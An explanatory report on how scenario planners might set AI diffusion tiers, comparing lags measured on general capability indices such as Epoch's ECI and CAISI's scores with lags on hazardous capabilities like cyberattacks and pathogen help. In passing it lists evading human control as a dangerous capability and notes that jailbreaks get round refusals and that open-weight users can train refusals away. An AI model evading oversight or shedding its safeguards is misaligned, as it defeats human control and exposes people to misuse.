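# Defining AI diffusion tiers by dangerous capabilities or by general benchmarks

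## What a diffusion variable is, and two ways to set its levels

A scenario set is a small collection of contrasting accounts of how the future might go. Planners use one to test a policy against several possible futures when no single forecast is reliable enough. The practice is well established in civil emergency planning. For example, the United States used 15 planning scenarios to derive a national list of the capabilities it would need in a crisis, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). A prominent set for AI is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote as a common baseline for UK departments. It contains five stories about the year 2030, each scored from 1 to 5 on six underlying variables, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how widely people adopt it.

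One of the six, "distribution and model access", concerns who has the technology. At the bottom of its scale, a few companies and countries monopolise development, closed systems far outperform open ones, and high costs keep the public from using the best models. At the top, many companies and countries compete, open systems are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best models.

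A diffusion variable is the part of a scenario set that covers how widely, and how soon, an AI capability becomes available beyond the developers who reached it first. Each of its levels is a diffusion tier. A tier needs a stated condition, so that two people with the same evidence would put the same world in the same tier. The GO-Science end points combine several conditions, which suits storytelling but makes some worlds hard to classify, such as one with ten rival laboratories that release nothing openly.

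"Diffusion" here means the step at which a capability becomes available to various users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way, in a causal chain that runs from development through diffusion and use to harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses it to mean economic uptake, which comes later and is slow because firms must build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. Availability is the relevant meaning for misuse, because a malicious user needs access to the capability whether or not the rest of the economy has reorganised around it.

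Planners need the variable mainly to judge how long defenders have and whom rules must reach. If a model can already break into a hospital's network but only three companies have one, the hospital has some time to prepare, and a government can deal with three companies. Once anyone can download the model, the hospital has no time left, and a rule would have to reach everyone with a suitable computer. How scenario writers construct axes like this one matters. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports about as much variance within a class of threat as between classes, and concludes that the scenario axes are more critical to planning than the names of the threats.

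### The lag, and the terms it rests on

The frontier is the highest capability that any released or evaluated model has shown by a given date. Some writers instead use the word for a regulatory category. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies "frontier AI models" to highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not they lead the field. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. A closed model stays under its developer's control, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface.

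The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a named class of models or actors reaching it:

lag(a, c) = T(a, c) − T(frontier, c)

Here c is the level, a is the class of actors, and T is the date of arrival. A class has arrived when its members can get a model to perform at level c, whether they trained it, rent it, or downloaded or stole it. If a closed model first reaches c in June 2027 and an open-weight model does so in March 2028, the lag for people who rely on open-weight models is nine months.

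The lag depends on both the follower group and the capability level c, so "the lag is six months" is incomplete without both. In Take-Off, the most extreme of the GO-Science stories, the US government has sole access to the leading systems, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. The lag can be measured only once the followers reach c. Until then, the time since the frontier reached c is only a lower bound. GO-Science, using 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, put the open-weight lag at around three months, but that figure covers only levels that open-weight models had already reached.

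The level c can be a score on a general test or a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that would materially help cause severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples: letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, causing catastrophe through cyberattacks, and evading human control. They admitted it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall.

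For the first example, the usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources they have, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Wherever a scenario writer draws the line between tiers, they have to express it as a threshold, an observable result that moves a model or a class of actors from one tier to the next.

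The time defenders have to prepare is close to the lag, but it can be shorter or longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. This period is shorter than the lag if the capability is discovered late, which can happen because developers may miss what their own model can do until the public has it. Defenders can also start preparing before any frontier model has the capability, if they have a confident forecast that it is coming. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes the term "adaptation buffer" for the window in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and counts better forecasting as one way to lengthen it. The tasks she had in mind for that window, such as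 screening orders for synthetic DNA or reworking the security of power and water companies, are slow, so a few months could decide whether anyone finishes them.

### How a capability spreads

The account that Pilz and colleagues gave starts from money. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of computing operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance p:

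p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time, so the same spending buys better performance each year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified a standard set of images with 93% accuracy; in 2021 it cost $5.

The equation implies two effects. With p fixed, the required spending falls, so more actors can afford that level of performance (the access effect). With i fixed, performance rises, so every actor can train a better model than before (the performance effect).

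Pilz and colleagues illustrated both with an imaginary "Capability X" and three actors who each keep their spending constant: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, nobody can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has a much better model and has probably discovered capabilities Y and Z.

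The performance effect lifts all three actors, so by itself it explains why the leaders stay ahead but not why their lead should grow. To explain a growing lead, Pilz and colleagues dropped the assumption of constant budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023; smaller actors cannot raise their spending that fast. Leaders also keep some of their algorithmic advances secret. The lead shrinks when a task has a ceiling, because the leaders cannot improve further and the others catch up. For example, accuracy at reading handwritten digits has been above 99% since the early 2000s.

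People can use a model without training one, which greatly shortens the lag before a capability spreads. A developer can sell access through a programming interface and keep its safeguards in place, meaning the refusals, monitoring and access limits meant to stop misuse. It can also publish the weights, which gives everyone the capability at once and irreversibly. Or a competitor, a state or a terrorist group can steal the weights. The falling cost of training sets an outer limit on how long a capability stays scarce, and release decisions and thefts determine how much sooner it spreads.

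### Fixed levels and moving ones

A scenario writer can define a tier as absolute, set at a fixed level of capability ("anyone can download a model that does X"), or relative, set at a distance from the frontier ("open-weight models trail by less than four months"). Toner drew the same distinction for policy, between "fixed-capability targets" and "frontier targets", and observed that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

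The access effect drives absolute tiers. Unless something stops it, every class of actor eventually crosses any fixed threshold and stays above it unless knowledge is lost. An absolute tier therefore moves in only one direction, and the uncertainty is about when each class will cross. A relative tier depends on how fast followers progress compared with leaders, so it can move either way or stay the same for a decade.

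*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) shows how much model counts can differ between a fixed compute threshold and one set relative to the largest training run. It forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 operations of training compute, above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models. The median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Subtracting each year-end median from the next gives about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The median forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date stays at 14 to 16 a year throughout.

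Compute is only a proxy for capability. It probably understates the contrast, because better algorithms can eventually bring the compute needed for a given capability below any fixed threshold.

Bernardi and colleagues pointed out that interventions aimed at an absolute level of capability would affect a growing number of small actors, perhaps one day individual citizens, while those aimed at relative performance may remain feasible. But whether a rule is feasible doesn't affect how dangerous a capability is. Smallpox made in a garage is just as deadly after the best laboratories have moved on to more advanced work, so Toner classed both bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as fixed-capability problems.

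### One invented case on both scales

Suppose a regulator of water companies wants a diffusion variable with three tiers. Her first draft uses a general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Diffusion is low if open-weight models, which anyone can download freely, trail the frontier by more than nine months on the index, medium if they trail by four to nine months, and high if they trail by less than four. Her second draft uses two dangerous tasks. Diffusion is low if nobody can use an open-weight model for either task, medium if anyone can have one attack a company's network from first entry to full control, and high if anyone can also get enough help from one to produce a known pathogen.

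She tests both drafts on two imaginary worlds. In both, the frontier is at 100 index points in January 2027, and models can carry out the network attack once they reach 110 points and provide the help with the pathogen once they reach 140.

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the frontier score | 40 points a year | 10 points a year |
| Lag of open-weight models | 12 months | 3 months |
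| Frontier reaches the network attack | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Anyone can have the attack done | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| Anyone can get the pathogen help | January 2029 | April 2031 |
| Tier by index lag, throughout | Low | High |
| Tier by hazardous task, July 2028 | Middling | Middling |
| Tier by hazardous task, July 2029 | High | Middling |

On the index scale, the slow world has high diffusion, and neither world ever changes tier. On the hazard scale, the two worlds are level in July 2028, but the fast world is worse a year later. A regulator who read only the index tiers would prepare for the wrong world. But she also needs to know the lag between the first demonstration of the network attack and its general availability, which is twelve months in the fast world and three in the slow one. If her companies need nine months to make repairs, she can wait for a demonstration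 in the fast world but must act on a forecast in the slow one. The hazard tier for July 2028 doesn't reflect this difference.

The GO-Science scenarios contain a similar inversion. Transformation Economy has the lowest possible distribution score, with open-weight systems trailing by around 18 months, while Open Frontier has the highest score and a significantly narrower gap. But progress has slowed in Open Frontier, whereas leading systems in Transformation Economy can automate most remote work from 2029 onwards. At the end of 2030, an open-weight model 18 months behind would match the frontier of mid-2029, so Transformation Economy would have the more capable open-weight models despite its lower distribution score. GO-Science does say that open-weight systems in Transformation Economy still give threat actors significant uplift, but it says so under the security variable. It also acknowledges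 in an annex that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow.

The regulator's drafts differ in two respects. One is general and relative, while the other is specific to hazards and absolute. Other pairings are possible. "Anyone can download a model that scores 110" is an absolute tier on a general index, and "open-weight models trail by five months on network attacks" is a relative tier for a hazard. The invented case also assumed, for convenience, that a given index score always brings the same hazardous abilities. Where that holds, the general index can also be used to set hazard tiers, because a writer can look up the score at which the danger begins.

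The hazard-based design takes more work to apply. Developers and outside groups publish benchmark scores for most notable models, and a lag can be calculated with one subtraction. To place a model on the hazard scale, evaluators must test it on the named task and put enough effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out the most it can do. To measure uplift, they must also compare people who have the model with people who do not. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that produced the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, tests models by security-critical domain, including some open-source models to study the spread of capability, but few organisations are in a position to do this.

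There has also been little agreement on what to measure. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI, GO-Science noted that no universally agreed metrics existed for particularly dangerous characteristics. A list of hazardous tasks also stops being useful once every open-weight model can perform them all, because the scale has nothing left to distinguish.

The choice between the designs therefore depends on which one provides the information that users of the scenarios need, whether that is the date of exposure, the length of warning or the number of actors, and on how much testing that would take.

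## Measuring diffusion with a general capability index

A single benchmark is poorly suited to tracking diffusion over several years because it distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. In data from Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. A much better model could have scored at most 8 points higher on GSM8K, and OTIS Mock AIME could barely distinguish GPT-4 from much weaker models.

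A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this happens within one to three years, and the period may be getting shorter. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

A general capability index avoids the problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

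### From test scores to one number

The ECI rests on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is model m's capability, its ECI score, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

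Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

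The same table shows how the index compares models that have no test in common. A model tested only on WeirdML that scored 59% would have the same estimated ECI, 150, as a model tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72%. In practice, Epoch lists a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable the model is.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities. The estimates depend on models that have been tested on several benchmarks. If models that do well elsewhere fail a new test, the fit gives that test a high difficulty. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) first fitted the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and choosing the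 values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which also gives each model a 90% interval.

The data determine only relative positions, since adding ten points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score can move when new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and about 147 in its May 2026 table. Part of that change probably comes from a new practice described in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which Epoch publishes one value per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark, whatever the settings. A scenario writer who wants an absolute tier on the index would do better to name a reference model than a number of points, as in "anyone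 can download a model as capable as GPT-5".

### Reading a lag off the frontier

When each model's score is plotted against its release date, the frontier forms a staircase that stays flat until a new model beats all earlier ones, then steps up. An open-weight model's lag is the horizontal distance, in time, from that model back to the staircase. Because two models rarely get exactly the same score, the analyst has to decide where on the staircase to measure from.

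Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gave it 151.6 points, which puts it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if counted from GPT-5. A straight line between the two closed models passes 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of just under seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 pointed out that using the nearest model above makes the estimate too short, while using the nearest one below makes it too long, and preferred to compare smooth lines fitted to each group.

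If the lag is counted from the date when some model had demonstrably reached a given level, the count has to start at the model scoring just above that level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to another general index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a June 2026 snapshot.

Epoch's own procedure allows for error in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

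Epoch's latest general figure for the average lag is four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months, the same figure GO-Science used for its scenarios.

A lag averaged over every day tends to be longer than one measured only on release days, because the lag grows until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro when it was released. If no better open-weight model had followed within a month, the lag would have grown to six months.

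Epoch also measured the vertical gap, which is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch likened this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, yet open-weight models trailed by four months on Epoch's main rule. Much of this discrepancy probably comes from that rule's lenient test for catching up, and some from the frontier advancing in uneven steps. A tier boundary at five months would put early 2026 in one tier under the lenient rule and in another under the strict one, so the tier's definition has to include the rule.

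Epoch's later findings, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* up to late October 2026, concern particular skills. On a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture assembly, for example, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. A single release can quickly change the overall gap. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Moonshot's Kimi K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, then less than three months old, but behind the leaders, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

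Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service first and planned to publish the weights eleven days later. Only the weights' release date counts for a tier about what anyone can download. A delay of eleven days makes little difference, but a developer could wait much longer.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a simpler formula than Epoch but controls its data more tightly. Epoch combines its own test runs with scores from developers and outside leaderboards. CAISI (2026) standardised the agent software and the token budgets, which limit how much text a model may process, and fitted the results task by task:

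p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

Here p_ij is the probability that model i solves task j, θ_i is the model's capability, and δ_j is the task's difficulty. The formula has no slope parameter that varies by task, so a given advantage in capability multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by the same factor on every task. CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally.

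CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task and a 400-point increase multiplies them by ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described 400 points as a tenfold increase in probability, which cannot be right in general because ten times a 50% probability would exceed 100%.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated up to then. It scored 800 points, give or take 28, against 1260 for GPT-5.5 with the same margin. The gap of 460 points converts to odds as follows:

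10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On any given task, then, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of success are about 14 times lower than GPT-5.5's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek's are 1 to 14, so DeepSeek solves it about 7% of the time. DeepSeek's success rate is 39% when GPT-5.5's is 90%, and about 88% when GPT-5.5's is 99%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the factor of 14 could be as low as about 11 or as high as about 18.

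These figures affect how much misuse risk can be inferred from a lag. The open-weight model is nearly useless on a single attempt at a task that is at the limit of what the best closed model can do. But the two are close to interchangeable on tasks the closed model almost always completes, and a user who can make several attempts may not notice the difference.

CAISI estimated the gap in months by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models. The DeepSeek model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Trend lines through each country's leading models also showed a gap of roughly eight months. These trend lines compare Chinese with American models, rather than open-weight with closed ones, so the estimate applies to a tier about open weights only if the best open-weight model is Chinese.

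### How the choice of tests moves the lag

DeepSeek's own evaluation implied a much shorter lag than the eight months CAISI found. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier.

CAISI's scores for individual benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
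|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition maths | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
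| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

If the suite contained only the benchmarks in the first five rows, the two models would score close together. The gap is wider on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, so it could not have picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also ran the model on cloud-based processors with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's figure for GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap.

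PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are also private, so developers cannot see the questions. According to Epoch, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, which suggests that open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public tests. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may understate the true gap.

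CAISI's table doesn't show how much of the effect is due to secrecy, because its private tests also require more abstract reasoning or longer independent work. The lag on private tests is probably still the better guide for misuse, because no developer has tuned a model on the particular network that an attacker wants to enter.

A model can lead its competitors on one test and lag far behind them on another. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in web-interface programming, ahead of every closed model tested. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

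### The case for the index

Results like these are a reason to combine many tests. In July 2026, a planner would have concluded that open-weight models had caught up if she used the programming ranking, but that they were far behind if she used FrontierMath. An index limits the influence of either result. It is also harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, since a developer would have to tune its model to dozens of tests. Epoch adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards, which report a result whether or not it favors the developer.

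The index also covers many models over a long period. Epoch's tables run from open-weight models of early 2023 that score around 100 to GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, and they include models that nobody has run on the same benchmark. A scenario writer can use the tables to calculate how the lag has changed since 2023. The series continues when a benchmark saturates because harder benchmarks replace it at the top of the scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks would feed into the index.

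Such a series is also useful for forecasting. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen in a nearly straight line, each year by about as much as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This trend is easy to extend to the year of a scenario and to adjust for slower or faster progress.

A combined capability score carries information about how much work a model can do alone. Ho and colleagues compared the score with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same check. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on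 only about ten models.

A general index is most useful for hazards that nobody has thought to test, because a list of dangerous tasks covers only what its writers foresaw. If hazardous abilities tend to rise with general ones, a short lag in general capability is a warning about all hazardous abilities, including those that no list covers.

The index is also easy to publish and check. Nobody can misuse a score on competition maths. A detailed account of which steps of an attack a model can complete might help an attacker, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reason to withhold it, and readers then have to take the tier on trust. Epoch's code is public, and Ho and colleagues reported that their original fit took a few seconds. Two departments that disagree about a general tier can rerun the calculation, which they could not do with a confidential test of pathogen design.

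### What the general score leaves out

The first weakness of a general index is its selection of tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general pool contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", so Epoch had to add 34 cyber tests to build a separate Cyber ECI. An open-weight model could become much better at attacking networks while its general score barely changed. CAISI does include cyber, but only at a fifth of the total weight, so the other four domains can hide a change in it. Biology appears only as science questions, and a model that answers them well might not be able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

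Ho and colleagues conceded that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. Their prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images. Such differences are more serious for models built for one purpose. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". A group that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking, at the expense of everything else, could produce a dangerous system with an unremarkable score. More probably, the system would have no score, because nobody would submit it to four general benchmarks.

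Epoch's separate indices for maths and software engineering do not solve this, because Epoch rescales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one family of models is unusually good at maths, but not whether maths ability has advanced or spread faster than other abilities.

Gaps in coverage also affect frontier models. Leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and a model without enough public results gets no general score. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. In such cases, the general lag is measured only from when a comparable model with enough public results appears, which makes the lag too short.

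## Why dangerous capabilities can spread at a different pace

These gaps in a general index would matter little if dangerous capabilities always rose at the same pace as general ones. There is fairly strong evidence that the two rise together.

### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far scores on safety benchmarks reflect general ability. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. This capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the two measures put the models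 in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones. WMDP scores correlated with general capability, measured by a composite of 12 tests, at 0.875 in biology, 0.811 in chemistry and 0.860 in cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because the researchers counted ignorance as safe.) Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at only 0.675 on average. Some of that difference is expected because a composite is less noisy than any single test, but the WMDP correlations are still high.

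A model's tendency to cause harm follows a different pattern from its ability to do so. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a popular measure of general quality and a model's tendency to avoid dangerous actions. Capability matters more for a tier about open weights, because users can train the refusals away.

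Today's open-weight models far outperform Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, the top scorers in Ren and colleagues' 2024 results, but later analyses still find a large shared factor in general benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, meaning it was closely tied to that factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

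The size of the shared factor depends on the data and the method. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half across a much wider range of tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), principal component analysis mixes the quirks of individual tests, such as their output formats, into its capability estimates, while factor analysis treats them as error. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another that found one.

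These later analyses mostly concern general benchmarks, so the evidence about hazards still rests largely on WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

A model can also know about a hazard without being able to act on that knowledge. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model had better theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity but posed no greater risk in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. *FUSE* (2026), a test of chemical and biological knowledge, found that accuracy on a subset of 138 "enabling" questions was up to 16.8 percentage points lower than on the full set, and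 concluded that general scientific proficiency overstates operational knowledge of hazards. These shortfalls change the lag between models only if they are larger for some models than for others.

### From index points to months

A residual is the difference between a model's score in one domain and the score its general ability would predict. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155. It does maths as well as expected of a model with a general index of 160, so its maths residual is +5.

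Suppose the frontier gains 15 index points a year, or 1.25 a month, both in general and in cyber. An open-weight model is 5 points weaker in cyber than its general score suggests. The extra delay is:

5 points ÷ 1.25 points per month = 4 months

If the model trails the frontier by four months in general, it trails by eight in cyber. The leading model can have a residual too, so the full calculation is:

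hazard lag = general lag + (r_leader − r_follower) / g

where r is each model's residual in the hazardous domain and g is the frontier's monthly gain. With a general lag of four months, a leader at +5 and a follower at −5 are twelve months apart in cyber. If the follower is at +5 and the leader at 0, the cyber lag is zero, so a dangerous capability can also spread faster than general ability. The delay depends on the pace of progress as well. At 30 points a year, a 5-point shortfall costs only two months.

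Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

The conversion assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals of the Epoch index come from modelling assumptions, so equal intervals may not represent equal differences in capability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 may not equal the step from 115 to 130. Where enough cyber scores exist, it is safer to plot the cyber frontier against time and measure the lag along the time axis, as with the general index. Stretching the vertical scale doesn't change that lag, because a model that matched an earlier one still matches it. Dividing by 1.25 is a shortcut for domains with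 too few scores to draw a frontier.

### Why a high correlation can hide a long delay

A correlation depends on how much the models in the sample differ, as well as on the size of their residuals. Suppose that residuals in cyber have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to general ability. If s is the standard deviation of the general scores, the correlation between general and cyber scores is:

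correlation = s / √(s² + 5²)

| Spread of general scores (s) | Correlation with cyber scores | Delay from a typical 5-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.97 | 4 months |
| 10 points | 0.89 | 4 months |
| 5 points | 0.71 | 4 months |
| 3 points | 0.51 | 4 months |

The residuals are equally large in every row. A researcher with the top row's sample would report that cyber ability is almost the same as general ability, but a typical shortfall would still double a four-month lag.

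Ren and colleagues tested models of widely varying ability, from a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Almost any test would rank those two the same way. But a diffusion lag depends on a handful of models near the top, and the best open-weight and closed models were only about 8 points apart on average in early 2026. The 2024 correlations are therefore good evidence that a much stronger model knows more about hazards, but weak evidence about which of two similar models is more dangerous.

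Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so they tend to agree with other benchmarks that span many years. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it might rank some of them differently.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect by analysing four benchmarks separately for each period. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the main component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared, it accounted for 64%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Four models are too few to establish a trend, as he concedes, and the newer models had nearly saturated some benchmarks, which may explain part of the fall.

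A test can also be almost unrelated to the shared factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a classic intelligence test made of picture puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This shows that standard benchmarks can correlate closely with one another and still fail to measure an ability, though the study covered no more than ten models and solving picture puzzles is not a dangerous capability.

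### Training aimed at coding

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but dangerous capabilities would spread differently. A developer catching up to the leaders would acquire them automatically in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would acquire them only if it trained for them or for something closely related.

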